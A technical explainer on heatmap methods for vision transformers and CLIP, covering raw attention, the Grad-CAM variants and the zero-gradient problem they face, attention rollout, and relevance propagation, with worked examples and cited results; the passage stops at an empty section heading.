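# Grad-CAM, CheferCAM and LeGrad: gradient and attention heatmaps for vision transformers and CLIP

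## Vision transformers, CLIP and heatmap explanations

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, pairs an image network (a vision transformer in its best version) with a text network and scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Both models output only numbers, with no indication of which part of the image produced them. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is an image-sized grid of scores meant to show how much each region mattered to one prediction. Researchers usually display it as a colour overlay on the image.

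Methods for making such maps include Grad-CAM, CheferCAM and LeGrad. Grad-CAM was first developed for older convolutional networks and has been adapted to transformers in several ways. CheferCAM weights attention by its gradient, while LeGrad uses the attention gradient itself. All three use quantities inside the network, so explaining them has to start with what the network computes.

### One image through a vision transformer

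Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their base model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. With a patch size of 16, it cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a patch token, which in the base model also has 768 entries. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because the tokens don't otherwise show where in the image each patch came from. It also puts a class token at the front, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers.

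Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network (an MLP block), which processes each token separately. For the attention step the layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key determines how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

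$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax exponentiates every entry and divides it by the sum of its row, so all weights are positive and each row adds up to one. Scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table $A$ is the attention map. Its row $i$ lists the weights that token $i$ applies to all tokens, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

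Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base model has 12 heads per layer with $d = 64$, and it joins their outputs and applies one more linear map. Across its 12 layers, a single image therefore produces 144 attention maps of 197 by 197 weights. A heatmap method has to reduce these weights, about 5.6 million numbers, to 196.

Neither step overwrites the tokens. The layer adds its result to what was already there, through what engineers call a residual connection:

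$$\hat z^{\,l} = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(z^{l-1})) + z^{l-1}, \qquad z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z^{\,l})) + \hat z^{\,l}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention step with all its heads, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard range. After a few layers, the token at position $j$ combines information from patch $j$ with information from other tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers. A heatmap that assigns a late token's score to its original patch relies on the token still mainly representing that patch.

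A classifier uses only the class token's final vector, which it multiplies by a weight vector for each class to get one score per class, the logit. It discards the last layer's outputs for the patches. CLIP's image encoder works the same way, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Grad-ECLIP* (2025). In the last layer, a patch can therefore influence the output only through the information that attention passes from it to the class token.

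### How CLIP scores an image against a prompt

Radford, Kim and colleagues describe CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The image encoder produces one vector, the text encoder (also a transformer) produces another, and a linear projection brings each into a shared space. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

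$$\cos(F_I, F_T) = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert},$$

which lies between −1 and 1 and ignores the vectors' lengths. In training, each batch held 32,768 pairs. The objective raised the cosine of the true pairs and lowered that of the roughly one billion mismatched pairings in the batch.

This procedure has no fixed set of classes, but a list of prompts is enough to make a classifier. The user writes "A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat." and so on, and the model computes the cosine of the image with each prompt, multiplies by a learned scale and applies a softmax. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 per cent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. They capped the scale at 100, and at that value a small difference in similarity can settle the classification.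 For example, cosines of 0.28 and 0.25 for two prompts become probabilities of about 95 and 5 per cent.

The wording of the text also affects CLIP's accuracy. A class name alone is often ambiguous. For example, "crane" in ImageNet can mean the bird or the construction machine. Placing the name in a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 such templates added another 3.5. Because the text vector changes with the wording, a heatmap computed from it can change too.

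SigLIP, a later family of image-text models from Google DeepMind, differs from CLIP in two respects. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues replaced the comparison across a batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair, based on the cosine times a learned scale plus a learned constant. That changes the training and leaves the score much as it was. The other difference matters more for heatmaps, because SigLIP has no class token. It has an attentional pooler, a final attention layer with one learned query $q_{\text{pool}}$ that is the same for every image. In the form that Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues give in *LeGrad* (2024),

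$$\bar z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{pool}}K^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

with keys and values computed from the patch tokens of the last layer. The patch outputs that CLIP throws away are here the direct source of the image vector, and the pooler's attention map has a single row per head.

The design came from a hardware problem. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) explains that adding a class token to 256 image patches makes a sequence of 257, which Google's TPU chips pad to a multiple of 128, using up to 50 per cent more memory. The pooler performed about as well as the class token in a side-by-side comparison. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues kept it in *SigLIP 2* (2025). They report zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 68.3 per cent for CLIP, 76.2 for SigLIP and 78.2 for SigLIP 2, using base-size models with 16-pixel patches at 224 pixels. SigLIP encoders are still in heavy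 use, and versions of SigLIP 2 hold the top nine places in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). A heatmap method that needs a class token cannot run on these encoders without changes.

### The target score and its gradient

A heatmap explains one number, the target score $s$. For an ordinary classifier $s$ is the logit of a class, and for CLIP it is the similarity between the image and a prompt. Bousselham and colleagues treat the two alike. Write $f$ for the final image vector, scaled to length one in CLIP, and $w$ for the vector to which the model compares it, either a class's learned weights or the text vector of a prompt. Then, apart from any constant,

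$$s = f \cdot w.$$

The choice of $s$ limits what the map can explain. In the example above, a map for the score of 0.28 explains the match with one prompt, but not the 0.03 margin by which that prompt won.

The gradient of $s$ with respect to some quantity in the network contains one partial derivative for each entry of that quantity. Each derivative is the rate at which $s$ changes when that entry changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If $\partial s/\partial A_{ij} = 0.2$, then raising the attention weight $A_{ij}$ by 0.01 raises $s$ by about 0.002. One backward pass computes all these derivatives, which is why gradient methods are fast. The attention gradient $\partial s/\partial A$ has the same shape as $A$. It is computed as if each weight could change alone, although in the network the softmax makes the rest of a row shrink when one weight grows.

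A derivative describes the network only near its current state. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues reviewed 57 heatmap papers in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026). They warn that gradients measure local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution, and that they can vanish or saturate. For example, let $s$ be the smaller of 1 and $x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. A slight change to either input leaves $s$ at 1, so both derivatives are zero. But setting both inputs to zero lowers $s$ to 0.

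| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $i, j$ | tokens; 0 is the class token, 1 to $n$ are the patch tokens |
| $l$ | layer, from 1 to $L$ |
| $h$ | head, from 1 to $H$ |
| $q, k, v$ | query, key and value of a token |
| $A^{l,h}_{ij}$ | weight that token $i$ applies to token $j$ in layer $l$, head $h$ |
| $f, w$ | image vector, and the class or text vector compared with it |
| $s$ | target score |
| $\partial s/\partial A$ | attention gradient |

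### Where the object is, and what the model used

People use heatmaps to find where a named object is in an image, or which regions the model used to compute its score. Localisation is how well the heatmap matches a mask of the object drawn by an annotator. Faithfulness is how well it reflects the regions the model used, which an annotator can't identify because they depend on the network.

Faithfulness to the model and agreement with an object mask diverge whenever a model relies on context. Suppose a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful map highlights the water and scores badly against a mask of the boat, while a map that covers the boat scores well but misleads the reader. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) likewise argues that scoring maps against annotations penalises faithful explanations of a classifier that exploits an object's surroundings. In *Transformer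 Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which started much of the work on transformer heatmaps, Chefer, Gur and Wolf noted that the field had not agreed whether a map should cover the whole object or only the sparse locations that lead the model to choose the label. They tested for both without settling the question.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues measured both properties on brain scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). They trained a convolutional network to tell three tumour types apart in 3,064 MRI slices, then trained a second version with an extra objective that kept its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image was cropped or flipped. The share of images in which the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour rose from 27 to 36 per cent. Masking tests, which remove or restore pixels in the order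 of their heatmap values and track the model's output, showed no such gain. One score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 and a third stayed at 0.57. These changes are no bigger than the spread between the study's five data splits, so faithfulness most likely did not change.

In the same data, both versions classified more than 94 per cent of the pituitary tumour images correctly, but the hottest pixel landed in the tumour less than 13 per cent of the time. The heatmaps may still have correctly shown what the network used, because earlier research had found that material outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour type in this dataset. This result comes from one dataset and one convolutional network, but the reasoning does not depend on the architecture.

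A map with no connection to the model can still localise objects well. *HiLRP* (2026), by Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, compared attribution methods on ten networks and included a fixed bright blob in the middle of the frame that ignored the image. On datasets of large, centred objects, the blob beat most real methods in average precision, a measure of how well a map ranks object pixels above the rest. A localisation score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline like this before it counts as evidence about a model. The paper also found that one common perturbation-based measure of faithfulness was indistinguishable from noise on these networks, because masking an important region often barely changed the prediction. The paper promotes its own method and test protocol, but the blob result is separate from those proposals.

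### Raw attention, the simplest heatmap

The easiest map to draw needs no gradient. Take the last layer's attention maps, keep the row of the class token, average it over the heads and drop the class token's weight on itself:

$$M_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A^{L,h}_{0j}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,n.$$

The remaining 196 numbers go back into a 14 by 14 grid, which interpolation enlarges to the size of the image. Some researchers keep one map per head instead of averaging them, as in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026). For SigLIP, the pooler's single row replaces the class token's row.

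This map is limited because it cannot change with the class or prompt being explained. The network computes every entry of $A$ before it compares $f$ with any $w$, and $M$ contains neither $w$ nor $s$. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the prompts "a cat" and "a dog" therefore give different scores but exactly the same heatmap. A method with this property is called class-agnostic. If the heatmap changes with the class or prompt, the method is called class-specific.

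Raw attention can still localise objects well. In a segmentation test by Chefer and colleagues, its overlap with the true object masks (mIoU) was 46.4 per cent, compared with 40.8 per cent for their transformer version of Grad-CAM, which is class-specific. A map doesn't need to be class-specific to score well when the task is to separate one foreground object from its background.

It also leaves out most of the computation. The output of attention is $\sum_j A_{0j}v_j$, so a patch with a large weight contributes little if its value vector hardly affects $s$, and lowers the score if its value vector points away from $w$. In $M$, both kinds of patch look important. Chefer and colleagues call reducing a head to its attention scores "myopic". A further difficulty in CLIP, reported by Zhao and colleagues, is that the last layer's attention is typically extremely sparse, with most of the weight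 on a few tokens.

Gradients bring the class back in. Since $s = f\cdot w$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}} = w \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}},$$

and a different prompt means a different $w$ and in general a different gradient. The formula does not guarantee that the resulting pictures differ to the eye. Chefer and colleagues observed that several older methods, which trace gradients all the way back to the input, produce nearly the same map whichever class they start from.

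## Grad-CAM and its adaptations to transformers

Grad-CAM was first used on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, each showing where in the image some visual pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard network of the time, has a grid of 14 by 14 positions, the same size as the patch grid of the base vision transformer. Grad-CAM's formula therefore seems easy to apply to a transformer, but it doesn't specify which layer and which tokens to use, and papers differ in their choices.

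### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM extends an earlier method called class activation mapping, or CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each channel over all positions and pass the averages to one linear layer. Write $X_{pk}$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, $N$ for the number of positions and $w_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class. The score is then

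$$s = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_p X_{pk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \Big(\sum_k w_k X_{pk}\Big), \qquad M_p = \sum_k w_k X_{pk}.$$

Swapping the two sums splits the score into one term per position, and these terms form the heatmap $M$. The average of $M$ equals the score apart from a constant, so the map accounts for the whole prediction at that layer.

The method only works on networks with this structure. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final fully connected layers of three well-known networks with the averaging step and trained the networks further. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one to two percentage points. The maps located objects well for networks trained without bounding boxes. Boxes drawn around the hot regions gave a top-5 localisation error of 37.1 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 34.2 per cent for AlexNet, a network trained with bounding boxes.

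Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. They replaced the weight $w_k$ with the average gradient of the target score over the channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial s}{\partial X_{pk}}, \qquad M_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k X_{pk}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM runs the image through the network, takes the gradient of $s$ with respect to the chosen layer's output, and averages it over positions to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU). In a CAM-type network, the gradient is $w_k/N$ at every position, so $\alpha_k$ equals $w_k$ up to a constant factor, and Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map apart from that factor and the ReLU. In any other network, $\alpha_k$ is an approximation because it treats everything after the chosen layer as linear.

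Removing the ReLU raised Grad-CAM's top-1 localisation error on ImageNet from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. They also found that the deepest convolutional layer usually gave the best-looking maps, and that shallower layers gave progressively worse ones. They attribute this to deep layers combining class-level information with some remaining information about position.

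The target can be any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption, which helped the method spread. The heatmaps also helped researchers find faults in models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to separate doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82 to 90 per cent.

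The evidence that the maps are faithful was weaker, even for convolutional networks. The same researchers covered patches of the image and measured how much the score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps, which is weak, though higher than the 0.208 for CAM.

### The zero-gradient problem

In the convolutional networks above, every position of the last grid feeds the class score. A vision transformer with a class token discards its final patch tokens, so with $z^L_j$ for the vector of token $j$ after the last layer $L$,

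$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z^L_j} = 0 \qquad \text{for } j = 1,\dots,n.$$

Chefer and colleagues pointed this out when looking for a version of Grad-CAM to compare with their own method. If the average covers only the patches, as in the original formula, every $\alpha_k$ is zero, so the heatmap is blank for every image and prompt.

Including the class token in the average avoids the blank map but changes its meaning. The only nonzero gradient is $g = \partial s/\partial z^L_0$, so the vector of channel weights is $g/(n+1)$ and

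$$M_j \propto \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g \cdot z^L_j\big).$$

For an ordinary classifier, ignoring the final layer normalisation, $g$ is the class vector $w$. The map then has the same form as CAM, $w \cdot z^L_j$, but it no longer splits the score into patch contributions, because the formula for the score contains no patch tokens. Each value is the score that the patch's final vector would get if it replaced the class token.

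In CLIP the result is roughly a similarity map, meaning a heatmap that compares each patch's feature directly with the text feature. It isn't exactly one, because CLIP divides the image vector by its length. Let $u_j$ be token $j$ after the linear projection into the shared space, $\hat u_0$ the class token's projected vector scaled to length one, and $w$ the text vector, also of length one. Differentiating the cosine gives

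$$M_j \propto \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w\cdot u_j - s\,(\hat u_0 \cdot u_j)\big).$$

The second term lowers the value of patches that resemble the image as a whole. Suppose $s = 0.28$ and all the patch vectors have length one. A patch with a cosine of 0.25 to the text and 0.6 to the image vector gets 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08. A patch with cosines of 0.20 and 0.8 gets 0.20 − 0.22 = −0.02, which the ReLU sets to zero. Zhao and colleagues note that background patches in CLIP can match the text better than the object does, so even the similarity part is a doubtful guide.

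One layer earlier, the patch tokens do receive gradients, because the last attention step takes them as input. But averaging those gradients over the patches loses the information about which patches the class token drew on. If we consider only the path through the value vectors and again leave out layer normalisation, the gradient at patch $j$ within one head is the attention weight $A_{0j}$ times a vector that is the same for all patches. The class token's attention weights add up to one, so apart from its weight on itself, the average gradient is the same whether the head attended to the dog or to the grass. Averaging loses nothing in CAM's networks because the gradient there is equal at all positions.

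SigLIP does not have the zero-gradient problem, because its pooler reads the last layer's patch tokens. Grad-CAM on token features runs there without modification.

### Different methods under one name

Researchers have dealt with the blank map by moving to an earlier layer or by using attention maps instead of token features. They call both versions Grad-CAM.

Bousselham and colleagues, in the supplement to *LeGrad*, treat the entries of the tokens as channels. With $z^l_{jk}$ for entry $k$ of token $j$ after layer $l$, and $d$ here for the number of entries in a token, their version is

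$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial z^l_{jk}}, \qquad M_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\alpha_k z^l_{jk}\Big), \quad j = 1,\dots,n.$$

The average includes the class token ($j = 0$), while the map covers only the patches. For ViT-B/16, the base model with 16-pixel patches, they chose layer 8 of 12 because it gave the best results in their trials, but they offer no theoretical reason for it. In convolutional networks, the deepest layer was best. One plausible cause of the difference is that information mixes between tokens, which weakens each token's link to its own patch in later layers.

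Zhao and colleagues also use token features, but take them from the penultimate layer and use the cosine similarity between image and text as the target. The resulting maps highlighted many points unrelated to the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the layer features of vision transformers are unsuitable for CAM methods in general. That conclusion is broad for a test of one layer, although Bousselham and colleagues' low scores at layer 8 give it some support.

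Chefer and colleagues left token features altogether. They took the attention maps of the last layer, kept the class token's row without its weight on itself, and reshaped it into the patch grid. Each head then plays the part of a channel, so the base model has 12 channels instead of 768:

$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{L,h}_{0j}}, \qquad M_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_h A^{L,h}_{0j}\Big).$$

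Bousselham and colleagues call nearly the same procedure AttentionCAM. Their formula averages the gradient over the entire attention map and omits the ReLU. The wider average makes little difference because, in the last layer, all rows except the class token's have zero gradient. For SigLIP, they use the pooler's attention map instead of the last layer's, which worked better in their tests.

| Channels | Layer | Gradient averaged over | Name and source |
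|---|---|---|---|
| Token entries | Layer 8 of ViT-B/16 | All tokens | Grad-CAM in Bousselham and colleagues |
| Token entries | Penultimate layer | Patch tokens | Grad-CAM in Zhao and colleagues |
| Attention heads | Last layer | Class token's row | Grad-CAM in Chefer and colleagues |
| Attention heads | Last layer | Whole attention map | AttentionCAM in Bousselham and colleagues |

Published results confirm that two papers use the name "Grad-CAM" for different algorithms. In an ImageNet masking test that removes the least important pixels first, Chefer and colleagues report 41.52 for their Grad-CAM using the predicted class and 42.02 using the true class. Bousselham and colleagues report nearly identical scores, 41.53 and 42.03, for AttentionCAM, but 43.17 and 42.97 for the method they call Grad-CAM.

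In the attention version, only the 12 head weights $\alpha_h$ depend on the prompt, while the attention maps they multiply are the same for every prompt. If every head attends equally to a cat and a dog, no choice of $\alpha_h$ can separate them.

The head weights can also be wrong, because the gradient average counts all patches equally, including those the head ignores. Suppose an object covers 10 per cent of the patches, with a derivative of 0.5 at each, and the background covers the rest, with a derivative of −0.1 at each. The average is 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04. A head that attends almost entirely to the object then gets a negative weight and lowers the object's value in the heatmap, even though attention to the object raises the score.

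### Testing the class token and the layer

Bousselham and colleagues tested some of these choices for token features on ViT-B/16. They used OpenImagesV7, a dataset in which annotators label individual points as inside or outside an object. They measured p-mIoU, the overlap between heatmap and object computed on those points. They also ran masking tests on ImageNet.

| Version of Grad-CAM | p-mIoU, OpenImagesV7 (higher is better) | Least important pixels removed first (higher is better) | Most important pixels removed first (lower is better) |
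|---|---|---|---|
| With class token | 8.72 | 45.26 | 22.86 |
| Without class token | 8.18 | 41.29 | 24.20 |
| Several layers, with class token | 9.51 | 45.31 | 22.54 |

Bousselham and colleagues consider both treatments of the class token valid, but prefer to include it because the model compares that token with the text. Including it improves localisation by half a point. It also improves the result of the first masking test by four points, which is enough to affect a comparison between methods.

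Combining layers helped only slightly. Bousselham and colleagues attribute this to activation ranges that differ between the layers of a vision transformer. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, so a layer with large activations can dominate the sum even if it is no more informative than the others. LeGrad avoids this problem by using only gradients. The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't include a version that rescales each layer's map before adding them, which would test it directly. All three versions score far below LeGrad's 48.38 on the same localisation test, so the handling of the class token cannot account for most of the gap.

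### LayerCAM, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM

Several successors to Grad-CAM change how the channels get their weights. LayerCAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, uses the positive gradient at each position instead of one average per channel:

$$M_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial X_{pk}}\Big) X_{pk}\Big).$$

LayerCAM weights each location by its own gradient, which keeps the spatial pattern that averaging removes. In convolutional networks, this also makes shallower layers usable, which adds fine detail. It does not solve the zero-gradient problem in transformers with a class token. At the last layer, the gradient at each patch is zero, so the map is blank however the class token is treated.

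*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each channel to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, runs the masked image through the network and takes the resulting class score as the channel's weight. The method can therefore use the last layer's patch tokens even though their gradient is zero. It needs a separate forward pass for each channel, or 768 passes per heatmap if it uses all 768 entries of the base vision transformer's tokens.

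*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduces that computation for CLIP. It uses gradients only to select the most promising channels, then weights those channels with forward passes, as ScoreCAM does. According to the project page *gScoreCAM, What objects is CLIP looking at?*, the method keeps 300 of 3,072 channels. Chen and colleagues report that it detects objects with CLIP about as well as ScoreCAM and runs 8 to 10 times faster, which fits the tenfold cut in channels. Because the selection step needs gradients, a transformer version would again have to avoid averaging over the last layer's patches alone.

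### Grad-CAM on CLIP in recent papers

Researchers began combining Grad-CAM with CLIP soon after CLIP appeared. *CLIPCAM* (2022) used the combination to locate objects and actions from a text description. More recent papers use the heatmaps as evidence about the model itself, which makes the choice of layer more important, but two papers from 2025 either don't state the layer or leave it unclear.

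Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, studied why CLIP attaches properties to the wrong objects. They applied Grad-CAM to CLIP's 24-layer ViT-L/14 image encoder. In a picture containing a red square and a green circle, the map highlighted the circle for the prompt "a green circle", but highlighted both shapes for "a green square", which matched nothing in the picture. They interpreted this as a failure to bind colour to shape.

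The description of the method is ambiguous. It places the measurement at "the final MLP layer" of the encoder but later refers to "a chosen layer". The formula averages over height and width and does not mention the class token. Read literally, the method uses only the patches at the last layer, which would give a blank map. The published maps are not blank, so the computation must have used an earlier layer or included the class token.

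The difference matters because, if the calculation used the last layer with the class token, the heat on both shapes shows that their patch features resemble the prompt, but not that the score depended on either shape. The target is also ambiguous, since one passage describes the gradient of the prompt's probability, which also depends on the other prompts in the list, and another describes the gradient of its similarity score. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues warn, when discussing single neurons, that late layers may hold information away from its original place in the image, and this caution also applies to their heatmaps.

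*CLIPin* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes an addition to CLIP's training and uses what it calls multimodal Grad-CAM to show the benefit. The paper compares heatmaps from three differently trained models on everyday photographs and on retinal images with outlined lesions. The CLIPin model's maps covered the objects more fully and matched the lesions better, which the paper presents as a sign of improved alignment between image and text. All the models used ViT-B/16, but the paper does not report which layer was used for the heatmaps. A change in training can alter how information and activation sizes are distributed across layers, so a layer that suits one model may not suit another. Without the layer, or a comparison over several layers, a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement in the maps comes from better alignment and how much from the choice of layer.

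## Attention rollout and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM computes its map from one layer, so it cannot show how earlier layers mixed the tokens. Attention rollout and relevance propagation use all the layers. Attention rollout multiplies their attention maps together. Relevance propagation starts from the score and works backwards towards the image, dividing the score among the units of each layer. Chefer and colleagues combined the two approaches in Transformer Attribution, the forerunner of CheferCAM.

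### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed rollout for text models, to estimate how much each input token contributes to a token deep in the network. Rollout averages the attention maps of a layer over its heads, mixes the result with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers:

$$\hat A^l = \frac12\Big(\frac1H\sum_h A^{l,h}\Big) + \frac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^L\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^1.$$

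The identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so half of each token's weight stays with the token itself. The heatmap is the class token's row of the product, without the class token's own entry.

Take a network with two layers and three tokens: the class token, patch 1 and patch 2. In layer 1, every token has the averaged attention weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). In layer 2, the class token has the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Raw attention from the last layer therefore favours patch 1 by 0.6 to 0.2. After mixing with the identity, the class token's row in layer 2 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and rollout gives

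$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3\\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.40 & 0.25 & 0.35\end{pmatrix}.$$

Patch 2 now has a higher value than patch 1, 0.35 compared with 0.25, because layer 1 had already mixed information from patch 2 into every token. Its value is the sum over three paths: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through the class token, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 through patch 1's token, and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 through its own token.

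Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer text transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the predicted probability. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage almost disappeared on a larger model that classifies sentiment, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

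They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from the class token to each input token. The narrowest pipe limits a path, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. In the example above, the maximum flow is 0.5 to patch 1 and 0.7 to patch 2, so the patches rank in the same order as in rollout. Attention flow did about as well as rollout in the blanking test (0.70) and somewhat better against input gradients (0.61 compared with 0.54). It needs far more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, so Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

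Chefer et al. had two main objections to rollout. Like raw attention, it gives the same map for every class. It also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. Suppose that, in the example, patch 2 raises the score by 0.18 along the path through the class token and lowers it by a total of 0.17 along the other two paths. Its net effect is 0.01, but rollout still assigns it 0.35.

Rollout also simplifies by giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, although some layers change a token much more than others. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the token vectors change. Some researchers choose rollout because it stays close to the attention weights. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it as the most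 direct readout of a transformer's routing, while acknowledging that it does not depend on the class.

### Relevance propagation and the conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015 for image classifiers, starts from the score and therefore keeps track of the class, at least in principle. It assigns a relevance of 1 to the target class and then works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $j$ to unit $i$, then

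$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} c_{ij'}}\,R_i, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i.$$

The second equation is the conservation rule, under which the total relevance is the same in every layer. If a unit's value of 10 is the sum of contributions of 8 and 2 from two inputs, the unit passes 80 per cent of its relevance to the first input and 20 per cent to the second.

The original version suits networks whose activations are never negative. It counts only positive contributions, so every fraction lies between 0 and 1. Transformers use activation functions that also produce negative values, so Chefer and colleagues adapted the rule for layers with learned weights by keeping only the input-weight pairs whose product is not negative. The adapted rule does not cover the residual (or skip) connection and the product of attention and values, which each combine two computed quantities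 and have no learned weights.

A skip connection adds two vectors $u$ and $v$. The rule conserves relevance here, but the individual shares can become enormous when the two nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues give the example $u = e^a$ and $v = 1 - e^a$, which add up to 1 for any $a$. An incoming relevance of 1 splits into

$$R^u = \frac{e^a}{1} = e^a, \qquad R^v = \frac{1-e^a}{1} = 1-e^a.$$

For $a = 5$ the shares are about 148.4 and −147.4. They still add up to 1, but splits in earlier layers can enlarge them further until they are meaningless.

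The simple rule does not conserve relevance in the product of attention and values. The output $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ is linear in the attention weights and in the values separately, so the rule assigns the full relevance to each, which doubles the total.

Chefer and colleagues treat both problems with one normalisation. Let $\Sigma_u$ and $\Sigma_v$ be the summed relevance of the two inputs and $T$ the total that arrived from the layer above. Then

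$$\bar R^u_j = \frac{R^u_j}{\Sigma_u}\cdot\frac{|\Sigma_u|}{|\Sigma_u|+|\Sigma_v|}\cdot T, \qquad \bar R^v_k = \frac{R^v_k}{\Sigma_v}\cdot\frac{|\Sigma_v|}{|\Sigma_u|+|\Sigma_v|}\cdot T.$$

Normalisation gives each input a total between 0 and $T$, and the two totals add up to $T$. In the example, 148.4 and −147.4 become 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the numbers stable but changes the sign of $v$'s total. Although $v$ lowered the output by 147, it now has a positive share of almost one half.

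Voita, Talbot and colleagues had avoided most of these difficulties in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They wanted to know which heads of a text transformer mattered, so they propagated relevance only as far as the heads, not to the input. Chefer and colleagues call this partial LRP. Used as a heatmap in their segmentation test, it reached 57.9 per cent mIoU, compared with 55.4 for rollout and 32.9 for LRP carried back to the image. But the heatmap hardly depends on the class. In a masking test, it scored 50.49 for both the predicted class and the true class.

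### Transformer Attribution step by step

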